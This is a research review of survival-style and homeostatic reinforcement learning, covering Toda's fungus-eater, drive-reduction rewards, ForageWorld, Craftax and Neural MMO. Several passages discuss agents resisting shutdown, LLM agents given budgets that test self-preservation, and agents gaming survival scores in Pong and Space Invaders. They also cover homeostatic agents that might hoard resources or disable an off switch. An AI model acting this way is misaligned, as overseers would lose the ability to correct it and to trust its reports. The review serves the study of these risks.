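# Training general AI agents in survival-style and resource-scarce environments

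## What survival-style training is and where the idea came from

Survival-style training places an artificial agent in a world where it must keep obtaining something it needs in order to keep acting. This may be food in a game, is battery charge for a robot, and can be money for a program on rented computers. Advocates expect an agent trained this way to become more generally capable than one that learns a list of tasks chosen by its designers. A Japanese psychologist described a robot of this kind in 1961 as a way of thinking about people, and roboticists have returned to the idea several times since. Agents built on large language models have given it a new form, because people can hand such an agent a budget and leave it running for weeks.

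### The basic terms, with one forager

*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) places a forager on a three-by-three grid with two objects, A and B. The forager's battery holds at most 100 points and loses one at every step. Eating A adds five points, while eating B halves the forager's chance of surviving to the next step. At the start, the forager has no information about which object is food.

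The forager is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and is affected by the results. It learns by *reinforcement learning*. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most methods also apply *discounting*, which shrinks a reward for each step until it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With a factor of 0.9 it counts for practically nothing, so the forager has no reason to set out now for a meal that far off.

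An *episode* is one run from start to reset, and a *terminal state* is a state after which the agent can no longer act, such as death. In ordinary reinforcement learning, death ends the episode, the experimenter resets the world, and the agent keeps what it has learned, so the forager can die thousands of times and go on learning. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) calls for a stricter kind of death, reserving the word "mortal" for agents that face states from which no outside reset brings them back. It notes that death in existing simulators is often just the passage from one run to the next.

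*Scarcity* depends on how much the environment supplies relative to how much an agent needs to survive. On Yoshida's grid, no object is more than four moves away and a meal provides enough charge for five steps, so a forager that can tell A from B easily keeps its charge up. Halving the meals makes its charge drift down however well it plays. *Homeostasis* means keeping internal quantities close to a target level, so more is not always better. Yoshida's forager is safest at 60 points, and at either 20 or 100 it has about a one-in-five chance of surviving to the next step.

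*Embodiment* means having a body, real or simulated, that the environment can change or damage. The forager barely has one, since it sees and moves as well at 5 points as at 60. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to give a simulated agent more of a body, including sensors that blur as energy falls, joints that fail after damage, and wear on the program that picks the actions. An *open-ended environment* keeps producing new challenges from which an agent can still learn. The three-by-three grid does not, because once the forager has learned what A is, it has little left to discover.

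### Why need might make an agent general, and why it might not

Robot designers normally decide in advance what to reward. The Adaptive Systems Group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) considers the need for this careful hand-design one of the main reasons intelligent robots do badly in real environments. The group points out that animals learn new behaviours in a wide variety of environments under two basic constraints, self-preservation and self-reproduction.

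In this proposal, hunger replaces the task list. It returns after every meal, so the agent is never finished. If food is out of sight, the agent has to explore, and if food is far away, it has to plan a trip that its reserves can cover. Memory helps when food grows back in the same places. If the usual source fails, an agent with only one habit dies. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that because later learning cannot undo death, an agent benefits from modeling the causes behind how the world works, what state its own body is in, and what other agents will do. They argue that such models carry over to new situations, unlike habits tied to one task.

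This argument has a gap, because simple creatures also meet their needs. Pfeifer and Scheier (1999), in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, count the single-celled organisms of 3.5 billion years ago among nature's successful survivors, and Yoshida's forager needs to do little more than tell A from B. Survival pressure seems to make an agent only as clever as its world requires. If so, much of the agent's intelligence comes from the variety of its world, and hunger may contribute less than its advocates think.

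The rival view is that if variety produces general ability, a designer can leave out the hunger and train an agent on a very large range of tasks or a very large amount of human writing. Large language models, for example, acquired broad abilities without having to keep an energy store full. Christov-Moore and colleagues grant that leaving out the body also makes simulation tractable, and that an agent which cannot break can go on acting indefinitely. But they argue that such an agent has much less capacity to change when its world changes. Experiments are needed to test whether they are right.

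The other objection, about safety, is that training an agent to keep going may also teach it to resist being stopped. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. They cite no experiment in which a vulnerable agent did so. An agent may also protect itself without any survival training, because most goals are easier to reach while it is running. The robot that the Japanese psychologist described in 1961 is an example.

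### Toda's fungus-eater

Yoshida's history begins with machines that looked after themselves. W. Ross Ashby's Homeostat restored its own stability after a disturbance, and Grey Walter's small robots explored a room and drove back to a charging station. Masanao Toda, a theoretical physicist turned psychologist, later made this theme a research programme with "The Design of a Fungus-Eater", which Hokkaido University's *Hokkaido Report of Psychology* lists under August 1961.

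The fungus-eater is an imaginary robot, alone on a distant planet, whose only purpose is to collect uranium ore. It gets its energy from wild fungi. Every activity uses energy, including thinking, and the robot dies when it runs out. In Pfeifer and Scheier's reading, Toda was objecting to a psychology that tested memory, perception and language separately, with increasingly narrow laboratory tasks. He proposed studying whole creatures, even very simple ones, that have to see, move, decide and feed themselves all at once.

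Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, worked out when the robot should choose food over ore. The robot travels along a chain of forks and burns one unit of energy per step. At each fork there is a probability *p* that one path has a fungus and the other a piece of ore, and the robot can take only one of them. A fungus supplies *a* units of energy, so a robot that takes it gives up one piece of ore and gains *a* further steps, which on average offer *p* × *a* further choices. If that product is below one, the robot gives up more ore than the extra steps can be expected to provide, so it should ignore food, collect ore and starve when its initial energy runs out. If the product is above one, it should collect food first. A robot with a known lifespan should gather enough fungus to last to the end, or one fungus short of that, and then take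 only ore.

The robot's goal does not include survival. When resources are plentiful, an observer would think the robot was greedily trying to survive, but it lets itself die when they are scarce. Toda and Miyamae describe this as the difference between a means value and an end value, and they built the game around that difference.

They also considered the case in which the game may stop without warning. Each future step then counts in proportion to the chance that the robot is still in play, so the chance of continuing acts as a discount factor. When that chance is constant, the best policy is to keep a fixed reserve, eating whenever the store falls to a certain level and mining otherwise. If the future is uncertain enough, the reserve shrinks to nothing. With *p* at 0.35 and *a* at 3, their product is 1.05 and food is just worth having, but a one-in-twenty chance of termination at every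 step makes it no longer worth having.

Nearly 200 students at Hokkaido University played a version of the game in which fungi were worth three units and no end was announced. Many settled on a steady reserve. In the group that Toda and Miyamae analysed player by player, the most common reserve was five units when *p* was 0.35 and four when it was 0.5. This fits the theory that players need smaller reserves when food is more plentiful, but only loosely, because Toda and Miyamae had not yet calculated which chance of termination would make five units correct. Another 24 students played with *p* at 0.3. Multiplied by the three units each fungus was worth, this gives 0.9, so they should have ignored food, but they kept eating. Toda and Miyamae suspected that these students found it dull to starve early and watch the others play, so staying in the game seems to have become valuable to them in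 itself.

### From thought experiment to robots

Pfeifer (1994) named his autonomous robots "New Fungus Eaters" after Toda's. The textbook he wrote with Scheier gives a useful test of self-sufficiency, which is whether an agent avoids deficits it can never make up. Their example is a robot that collects soda cans in an office but spends so long charging that more cans pile up than it can clear in its remaining time. It fails the test even though its battery is full. An agent in the real world has to divide its time between doing its job and keeping itself running.

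Artificial life, the field that tries to produce lifelike behaviour in software and machines, explored the same theme in many forms. According to *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), most of this work took place in small closed worlds where researchers fixed the rules and the flow of resources in advance.

In the early 2000s, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya and his colleagues added learning to the idea with robots called Cyber Rodents. Each was 22 centimetres long, with a camera, two wheels and a magnetic jaw that latched onto battery packs on the floor. At first, a robot wandered randomly. Each pack it caught earned a reward, and by linking rewards to what it had just seen and done, it learned to drive straight to the nearest pack. The robots could also copy "genes" to each other by infrared. These genes were learning settings, such as how fast memory updated and how widely the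 robot explored. The researchers scored each robot by how many packs it caught in a fixed period, then mixed and mutated the best robots' genes to create a new generation. *I Rodent*, in MIT Technology Review, describes one robot that sat still while others foraged. Doya called it lazy because it spent no energy on getting a reward.

Doya wanted to understand what emotions are for. He thought a robot could need something like them only if its performance affected whether it stayed switched on. He did not expect such robots to be of practical use soon. In later work, described on OIST's page *適応システムグループ*, the group studies what kinds of reward evolve when an agent's internal energy determines whether it survives, dies or reproduces.

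### Four roles that survival can play

The Cyber Rodent project used survival in two ways, and other experiments can use it in two more. The conclusions an experiment supports depend on which of these it uses.

Survival can be a *score*, with the experimenter comparing how long agents last, however they came to behave as they do. It can be a *reward*, so that agents are trained to stay alive. Yoshida uses it as both. The forager's reward depends on its chance of being alive at the next step, and the test of the method is whether the forager survives. Survival can also be a *filter* on which behaviours get copied. Agents that last, or that gather the most energy, pass on their settings, and the others leave no descendants. A filter works even if no individual learns anything. In the Cyber Rodents, each robot learned from the reward to approach batteries, while the filter tuned how it learned.

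The remaining role is a *condition imposed on an already trained model*. Masumori and colleagues give language-model agents a fixed monthly budget, deduct from it every time an agent calls the model, and treat an empty budget as death. They don't retrain the model, and what an agent learns is stored in text files that it reads when it next runs.

Such an experiment provides no direct evidence about what survival training does, because no survival training has taken place. If the agent starts to save money, the habit may come from the model's training text, which was written by people who had bills to pay and lives to protect. It may also come from the instructions (Masumori and colleagues removed a default clause in their agent software that discouraged self-preservation) or from notes the agent wrote earlier. The budget brought out the behaviour but did not give the model the underlying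 ability. Masumori and colleagues interpret the evidence in much the same way, suggesting that a disposition to self-maintenance may already be latent in language models. Nor would an agent that squanders its budget be evidence against survival training. These experiments are still useful because they can show how present-day models behave when their continuation is at stake.

### Three questions for any such set-up

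An agent's long survival in its training world is weak evidence that survival pressure produces general ability, since a single good habit may account for it. A convincing test would train two agents in the same world, only one of them under survival pressure, and then move both to a world that neither has seen. Without the unpressured agent for comparison, researchers can't tell whether any general ability came from the pressure or from the variety of the training world.

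Survival-style training may be hard to build at a useful scale because reinforcement learning usually takes many failures. In simulation, these failures use computing time, but in hardware, a real death destroys a robot. The Cyber Rodent team therefore ran the generations in simulation and then checked the resulting settings on physical robots. The closer a set-up comes to the irreversible death that Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind, the fewer attempts it allows.

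Toda's distinction between means and ends is more useful for understanding how an agent responds to a threat to its survival than a record of whether it protected itself. An agent that values survival only as a means should give it up once it no longer serves the goal, as the fungus-eater does when *p* × *a* falls below one. An agent for which survival has become an end will keep eating, as the 24 students in Hokkaido did. Both agents behave the same way when resources are plentiful, so an experimenter has to create a case in which staying alive conflicts with doing the job.

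## Agents rewarded for keeping their needs met

The simplest survival reward gives an agent one point for every step it lives. If the agent survives each step with probability *p* and has a discount factor of 0.99, its expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.99*p*) points, which is about 50 when *p* is 0.99 and 91 when *p* is 0.999. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 extends the agent's expected life from about 100 steps to 1,000, but its expected discounted reward less than doubles because discounting caps it at 100 points, even for an agent that never dies.

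An agent on this reward earns the same point whether it is well fed or one step from starving, so the reward doesn't signal that death is near. Yoshida derived a reward that falls as the risk of death rises. The probability of surviving many steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, and reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. The reward at each step is therefore the logarithm of the agent's chance of surviving to the next. Certain survival earns zero, an even chance earns −0.69, and a one-in-five chance earns −1.6. On Yoshida's grid, as long as the forager leaves the harmful object alone, the reward is minus the squared distance of the battery from 60, divided by 1,000, so the agent maximises its chance of survival by keeping the battery near 60.

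The agent maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of its survival probability, so it can favour a strategy with a lower chance of survival. Suppose one strategy always gives a 50% chance of surviving the whole run, while another leads with equal odds to a safe region (90% survival) or a dangerous one (20%). The second strategy gives a higher overall chance of survival, 55%, but its average logarithm is −0.86, against −0.69 for the first, so the agent learns to avoid it. The method also assumes that the agent already knows its chance of dying in each bodily state. Yoshida suggests that animals might get this knowledge from evolution.

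In the experiment, a forager that acted at random could not live longer than 25 steps. The learning forager's median lifespan grew well beyond that, its battery stayed near 60, and in tests it typically ate none of the harmful objects.

### Reward as the fall in a need

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) asked how an animal's brain might turn bodily needs into rewards. They defined a *drive* as the distance between the body's current state and its target levels. An action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so an action that increases the drive earns a negative reward.

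An agent can be rewarded for reducing its drive, defined here as the sum of its squared deficits. If its water is 20 units below target and its food is 5 below, its drive is 400 + 25 = 425. Drinking 5 units cuts the water deficit to 15 and the drive to 250, so the agent earns 175. Eating 5 units instead earns only 25, because a small deficit adds little to the drive. Once the agent has reached its food target, eating another 5 units raises the drive by 25, so the reward is −25.

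Keramati and Gutkin leave the exponents in the formula open. A common choice is to raise each deficit to the fourth power, add the results and take the square root of the sum. The table compares both versions with a reward of one point per unit consumed, and every case starts with the same thirsty agent.

| Action | Squared deficits | Fourth powers, then square root | One point per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
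| Drink 5 | 175 | 174 | 5 |
| Eat 5 | 25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Eat 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Drink 20 | 400 | 376 | 20 |
| Drink 50 | −500 | −500 | 50 |

With the fourth powers, severe thirst removes almost all the value of food. The same meal would earn a reward of 25 if the agent were not thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this effect because animals show it, such as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The last column doesn't have this effect. It rewards the agent per unit, so the agent gains from every further drink, however much it has already had.

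Their main result is that an agent which maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from target, provided it discounts the future. For an agent that acts in separate steps, a little algebra shows why. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive one step later, and so on, with γ as the discount factor. The discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can collect more reward only by keeping the later drives small. Without discounting, the gains and losses along the way cancel out, so only the starting and final drives matter. An agent that nearly dies of thirst and then drinks would score the same as one that never gets thirsty.

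An agent that learns by trial and error may die from an error before it can learn from it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their target and could raise or lower their internal state by one unit at a time. Over 1,500 trials, none strayed more than 61 units from the target. An agent acting at random rarely takes many steps in the same direction, and each step away from the target brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it. The agents therefore learned to avoid extreme states without ever reaching them.

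The agents in that simulation did not run down on their own, however. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) point out in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* that an idle agent in the original theory stays as it is, while a real body keeps running down. They gave their agent two resources to find in a square arena and an internal state that drifts even when it does nothing. The agent also builds up muscle fatigue if it moves for too long without resting, and a separate fatigue if it goes too long without sleep. It too learned to regulate itself, but because its state kept drifting, it could never reach its targets and then stop acting.

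### When dying pays

A badly designed survival reward can teach an agent to die. No gains or losses follow death, so the learning algorithm assigns it a value of zero. Designers often subtract a little reward at each step to make an agent hurry. If the agent loses one point per step and a meal worth ten points is twenty steps away, reaching the meal gives a total of −10 before discounting, and the agent scores higher by jumping off a nearby cliff. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing one point per step forever is worth −100, so an agent that expects no other reward will prefer to live only if the penalty for dying exceeds 100 points.

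Yoshida's reward could cause this problem because it is never above zero. His foragers avoided it, probably because the penalty near the target is so small. At a battery level of 55 the penalty is 0.025 per step, so a forager that can feed itself gains very little by dying.

Drive reduction has a less obvious version of the same fault. An agent that has met all its needs starts with D₀ at zero, so by the formula above its future rewards can add up to zero at best, and to less as soon as its levels drift. If death counts as zero, the agent does best to die while its needs are still met. This fault can appear when an engineer puts Keramati and Gutkin's equations into a game that ends, though it does not arise in the original equations because they have no terminal state. The engineer can fix it by adding a bonus for each step lived, or by penalizing the agent at death as if it had fallen into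 a large and permanent deficit.

### When staying alive is all that counts

Agents can also survive in ways that are of no use to anyone. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) selected agents by survival alone, with no reward. Each agent was a small neural network in a row of cells. At every step it had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell, so agents that lived longer tended to leave more copies. They ran this process on a single processor core in old Atari games and simple robot simulations, which took between a minute and a day depending on the task.

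In their version of *Pong*, an agent died when it let the ball past. The population found a spot where the agent could keep its paddle still and the computer opponent would return the ball to the same place forever. In a boxing game where a single punch was fatal, the agents stood in a corner and jabbed in a rhythm that made the opponent walk into the punches, back off and return without ever throwing one. In *Space Invaders*, clearing the screen ended the game and the agent's life, so the agents shot every alien except one and then kept dodging it.

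These are cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the measured objective, here lifespan, without doing what the designers wanted. The *Pong* agents exploited a predictable opponent. The *Space Invaders* agents could hack the reward without a flaw in the simulator, because the researchers had defined death in a way that counted winning as dying.

Schmidgall and Hays then added hunger, so that an agent had to do something useful at regular intervals or die. *Pong* agents that had to score points found another paddle position from which they could not lose and occasionally scored, which was still an exploit but now won the game. A simulated arm that had to touch targets to get energy learned to whirl in a circle, stretching and folding to sweep over every place a target could be. When the researchers made movement use energy, the arm went back to slow, precise reaching. Hunger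 seems to help to the extent that the agent can satisfy it only by doing the intended job. Schmidgall and Hays chose their games in advance and reported the first solution they got for each, so they did not select the most amusing results. However, they did not measure how often such exploits appear.

### Four needs and one body

An agent with several needs must decide which to serve first. In the approach described so far, the designer combines all the needs into one drive and trains one network on it. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares this with training a separate network for each need.

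Their agent moved around a small grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and could see only the three-by-three area around it. Its four internal levels started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. It learned over a single episode of 30,000 steps, with no resets. In the modular agent, each of the four networks received reward for only one need and estimated how good each move would be for that need. The agent added up the four estimates and made the move with the highest total. The single-network agent used the fourth-power drive from the table above. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and the researchers tuned the discount factor to suit the single network.

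The longer that network made random moves at the start, up to 10,000 steps, the better it performed. With almost no random moves, the modular agent did as well as the best single-network agents. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because different needs control the agent's moves at different times. When hunger leads the agent to food, the network responsible for water receives observations from places it would not have led the agent to.

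Halfway through, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. This is useful evidence about how to build an agent with several needs, at least on a toy grid. It does not show whether having needs makes an agent more capable, because both agents had the same four needs and neither could die from neglecting them.

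### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in ForageWorld, a much harder world adapted from the survival game Craftax. The arena measures 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees a window of 9 by 11. Cows provide food but become scarce where the agent has been eating them, while lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they see it. The agent has to manage its health, food, drink and energy, and it regains energy only by sleeping, when it can't move. Hunger and thirst reduce its health, and it dies when its health reaches zero. Every episode has a new layout and can last up to 100,000 steps, though even skilled agents usually die sooner.

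At each step the agent receives 0.1 points, plus 0.1 for each of the four levels that is above half its maximum and minus 0.1 for each that is below. It earns 0.5 when all four are above half. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only in that case, but by their formula an agent with two levels below half still earns 0.1. The reward turns negative when three are below, so only an agent in very poor condition could gain by dying early.

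The main agent used a recurrent network, which carries numbers forward from step to step as a kind of memory. It had 512 of these numbers and about 6.5 million parameters. Training took three billion steps, or 24 to 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, each agent cost roughly $70 to $145 to train.

Early in training, agents mostly stayed near their starting point and waited. After about 20,000 rounds of updates, they abruptly began to travel further, make tools more often and balance food against water. The baseline settings schedule the removal of most of the network's connections at step 20,000, which may partly explain the timing of the change.

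The researchers then froze the trained networks and put them in new arenas. The agents explored in widening loops and later went straight back to food patches they had found. Across nearly 8,000 such choices, five agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

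Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested what the memory held by fitting a linear formula that predicted the agent's position from the 512 numbers. The formula did better than chance for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past and equally far in the future. They interpret this as memory and planning in a network they had not given an explicit model of the world.

However, the researchers also trained this network on a side task, estimating its own position relative to where it started. When they removed the side task, the formula did no better than chance, so the survival reward alone had not produced a position signal that their method could detect. Agents without the side task moved in much the same way but did worse in large arenas, so knowing their position probably helped the other agents. The evidence for planning is weaker still. An agent that follows regular routes has a partly predictable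 future position, and reading that position from the network does not show that the agent used it to choose where to go.

All the agents in these comparisons trained for survival. The experiment had no agent without needs to meet, so it can't show whether those needs mattered. Memory would help with almost any goal in a large world that an agent can only partly see.

### Are needs that can be satisfied safer?

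Some researchers propose homeostasis as a safety measure. An agent that maximises a quantity without limit always has a use for more resources, but one with a target of twenty units of water has no use for a fiftieth. Having several competing needs also discourages an agent from sacrificing everything to one of them. Homeostatic agents can also be risk-averse. If the reward is the reduction in the squared deficit and water is 20 units below target, a certain 5 units earns 175, while an even chance of 10 units or nothing earns 150 on average. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from economics and argues for replacing optimisation with satisficing, or settling for enough.

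Results from ForageWorld modestly support this idea. Its agents get no extra reward for keeping a need's level far above half, and trained agents ate only about once every 95 steps. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no comparison with agents rewarded for every cow they eat, so it is unclear how much of this restraint comes from the reward.

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposed safety benchmarks in which agents have to keep several quantities in balance and share resources with others. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave simplified tasks of this kind to large language models. At each step a model received its current levels and rewards as text, and the rewards fell if a level rose too high or dropped too low. Models often began well, but later in a run some started to increase one quantity without limit, which homeostasis is supposed to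 prevent, even though their context windows were far from full. The study tested already trained models rather than homeostatic training, but it suggests that describing a bounded goal to a capable model is not enough to make it behave like a bounded agent.

The proposal also has a gap, because the drive formula penalises too much water in the body but not water stored outside it. An agent that looks ahead has a reason to store water, since it will be thirsty again. Keramati and Gutkin's own theory predicts this kind of foresight. In one simulation, a cue always came before a forced drop in body temperature, and the agent learned to start warming itself at the cue, while its temperature was still on target.

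Such an agent still maximises how closely it can expect to stay to its targets over its whole future. It can nearly always improve this by adding another reserve, guarding its supplies or building a helper that has no limits of its own. Risk aversion makes the problem worse, because rare but severe shortages weigh heavily in the agent's calculations. Satiable needs limit how much an agent consumes at a time, but they don't clearly limit how much it will do to protect its future supply, which could include disabling its off switch.

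## Survival games as training grounds

Craftax, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues adapted into ForageWorld, is one of several games in which researchers train agents to find food, avoid danger and make tools. Each game requires many abilities in the same world, so its designers hope that doing well in it indicates general competence. The table compares five of these games.

| Game | What the agent observes | Actions | Needs | Causes of death | What earns reward |
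|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural MMO | Nearby squares, and the health, food, water and position of agents on them | Move in four directions, attack in three styles | Food, water | Hunger, thirst, lava, attacks by other agents or computer-run characters | −1 for dying, otherwise nothing |
| Crafter | A small image of the surrounding 9 × 7 squares and the agent's inventory | 17 | Food, water, rest | Unmet needs, zombies, skeletons, lava | 22 achievements |
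| Craftax | The surrounding 9 × 11 squares and inventory, usually as a list of 8,268 numbers | 43 | Food, water, rest | As in Crafter, plus stronger monsters underground | 65 achievements |
| Avalon | A 96 × 96 image with depth, the position of body and hands, and energy | 21 controls for head, body and hands | Energy | Loss of all energy, for example through predators or falls | Change in energy |
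| Minecraft | First-person video | Keyboard and mouse | Food | Hunger, monsters, falls, drowning | Set by each experimenter |

### A new world for every life

All five games use *procedural generation*, in which a program lays out terrain, food and enemies from a random number called a seed. Each seed always produces the same world, so researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others, whose worlds it has never seen. Testing on new worlds matters because an agent that always starts on the same map can do well by memorising the way to the food.

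In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of training maps affects survival on unseen maps. Agents that trained on a single map lived for an average of 66 steps during training but only 53 on unseen maps. With 32 training maps, both averages were 62. Thirty-two maps may be enough because agents start all around the edge of each map, which gives about a thousand distinct starting points in total. Agents that trained on 16,384 maps lived for an average of 52 steps during training and 53 on unseen maps, but they also fought more, and the researchers did not train all the agents for the same length of time.

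When an algorithm chooses the training worlds, an agent's results in them can also overstate its ability. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried a method that swaps squares in the training worlds to keep them challenging. The agents found diamonds in more than 30% of the altered worlds but in 7% of ordinary ones, possibly because the swaps had put resources closer to the start.

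Testing an agent in unseen worlds from the same generator shows whether it can cope with new arrangements of familiar things. Advocates of survival training promise something closer to coping with new kinds of problems, which this method doesn't test.

### Competition in Neural MMO

Neural MMO imitates online role-playing games and holds up to 1,024 agents on one map. Food grows on forest squares and takes time to grow back, while a few pools supply endless water. An agent that runs out of food or water loses health.

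The default reward is −1 for dying. An agent that dies after *T* steps has a discounted reward of −γ^*T*, where γ is the discount factor, so the penalty is smaller the later it dies. A reward of one point per step would instead total (1 − γ^*T*)/(1 − γ). This equals the first reward plus one, all divided by the constant 1 − γ, so the same behaviour maximises both.

With survival as their only reward, the agents first learned to forage and explore, and then to attack each other. Later they learned to pick out computer-run characters that don't fight back and that drop armour when they die. Suarez and colleagues attribute this progression to competition, since every agent's improvement makes the world harder for the others. Competition also makes lifespan a misleading score, because average lifespan fell once the agents could fight, even though each of them had become more capable.

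In another experiment, Suarez and colleagues switched off combat and trained populations of up to 4, 32 or 256 agents for a day. Agents from small populations fed close to where they started, while those from large populations spread over the whole map in search of food that no other agent was eating. When the researchers put agents from small populations into a crowded world, many starved. The agents seem to have learned to explore because food was scarce, although a crowd may also provide more varied experience to learn from.

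The agents were still poor survivors. On small maps, trained agents that could only forage lived for 132 steps on average, while a hand-written program that searched for the nearest food and water lived for 252. On large maps, the agents lived for 356 steps and the program for 3,224.

*Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) splits the game into a collection of smaller ones called Meta MMO. In one, 128 agents earn a reward for each step they survive. In others, teams hold a hill or protect a leader. The researchers trained specialists on one game each and generalists on several. After equal practice at a given game, the generalist played it about as well as the specialist or better. The generalist had more practice overall, so the result shows that experience of other games did no harm and often helped. This favours the view that variety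 produces general ability, but the ability was limited. Even the best agents completed fewer than 16% of a set of varied tasks.

### Crafter's 22 achievements

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. As in ForageWorld, the agent loses health when its needs are not met. At night, the agent sees less and zombies appear more often, so it needs shelter to sleep safely. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

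The agent earns one point the first time in an episode that it unlocks each achievement. Some achievements meet a need, such as drinking or eating a cow. Most are steps towards better tools, ending with an iron pickaxe that can mine a diamond. The agent also gains 0.1 points for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. Since it starts with nine health points, an agent that dies loses a net 0.9 points from health over the episode, which is less than it earns from one achievement. Staying alive therefore matters mainly because it lets the agent unlock more achievements.

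Crafter's headline score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates, which rewards breadth. The formula adds one to each percentage before averaging, so going from never collecting diamonds to collecting them in 1% of episodes doubles that term, while improving wood collection from 90% to 95% raises its term by only about 5%.

Each agent had one million steps to learn. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and practises inside that model, scored 10.0%. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 4.6%, and random play scored 1.6%. Five human experts scored 50.5%, although they found a diamond in only 12% of their games. The comparison favours the humans, because they had hours of practice before Hafner recorded them, while an agent's score includes its first attempts.

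Hafner also trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps and saw it dig caves and close the entrances with stone at night. Sometimes it planted saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. These are good examples of behaviour that a need can encourage, but Hafner observed them without comparing the agent with others that never got hungry.

### How a billion steps became affordable

Reinforcement learning usually needs far more than a million steps. In a conventional set-up, the game runs on the main processor and the neural network on the graphics processor, and data has to pass between them at every step. Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter in JAX, a library that compiles code for graphics processors. The game and the learning then ran on the same chip, with up to 4,096 copies of the game running in parallel.

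They timed several games on a machine with one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The table shows how long a billion steps would take at each game's best speed and what they would cost, again assuming $3 an hour, which is probably high for such a card.

| Game | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic (Crafter rewritten) | 405,618 | 41 minutes | $2 |
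| Craftax | 266,961 | 62 minutes | $3 |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 7 days | $530 |
| Minecraft, through the MineRL interface | 133 | 87 days | $6,300 |

The Minecraft speed was measured during random play with no learning, so training would be slower. Avalon simulates about 7,000 steps per second, so a billion steps take about 40 hours. Choe and colleagues' survival game processed about 2,900 agent steps per second during training, also on an RTX 4090, and would take about four days to reach a billion. A person playing at five steps per second would take more than six years.

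Running on a graphics processor restricts what the game can contain. JAX requires every list to have a fixed size, so Craftax-Classic allows at most three zombies, three cows and two skeletons at a time. Deaths also add computation, because each one requires a new world. A direct JAX version would generate a world for every copy of the game at every step and discard over 99% of them. Matthews and colleagues instead generate one for every sixteen copies, which roughly doubles Craftax's speed.

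PPO earned about 90% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic after a billion steps, so Matthews and colleagues made a harder game, Craftax. It has nine floors, with different monsters on each and potions whose effects change every episode. The game also requires planning. For example, according to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), an agent has to kill eight hostile creatures to leave one of the dungeon floors, and it can find the materials for torches only on the floors above.

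At first, every achievement in Craftax was worth one point. Agents usually died quickly in the dungeons, so they learned to stay out. The danger of dying thus discouraged exploration, whereas advocates of survival training expect hunger to encourage it. To get agents to return to the dungeons, Matthews and colleagues raised the value of harder achievements to three, five or eight points. Even with the new rewards, no agent made real progress on the harder achievements, and training for ten billion steps barely helped.

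### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Learning on Craftax-Classic has become much more data-efficient. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) reports 67.4% of the maximum reward after one million steps, slightly above the 65.0% of Hafner's human experts. DreamerV3 reached 53.2%.

Longer training has not made these agents survive for long. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examined a PPO agent after ten billion steps on Craftax-Classic. It unlocked almost every achievement in a typical episode and found a diamond in 35% of 10,000 test episodes. Yet the median episode lasted 632 steps, about two minutes at human speed, and only five episodes reached the 10,000-step limit. The agent must have died in nearly all the others. Each achievement earns a reward only once, so an agent that has collected most of them has little more to gain by staying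 alive. Like Toda's fungus-eater, it seems to have learned to survive for the sake of other rewards rather than for its own sake.

The full version of Craftax has been harder for trained agents. According to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best agent at that time averaged only 18% of the maximum reward. *SCALAR* (2026) used a language model to plan a sequence of skills and reinforcement learning to train each one. Its agents found diamonds in 88% of episodes, compared with 47% for the best baseline, but reached the third floor in only 9%.

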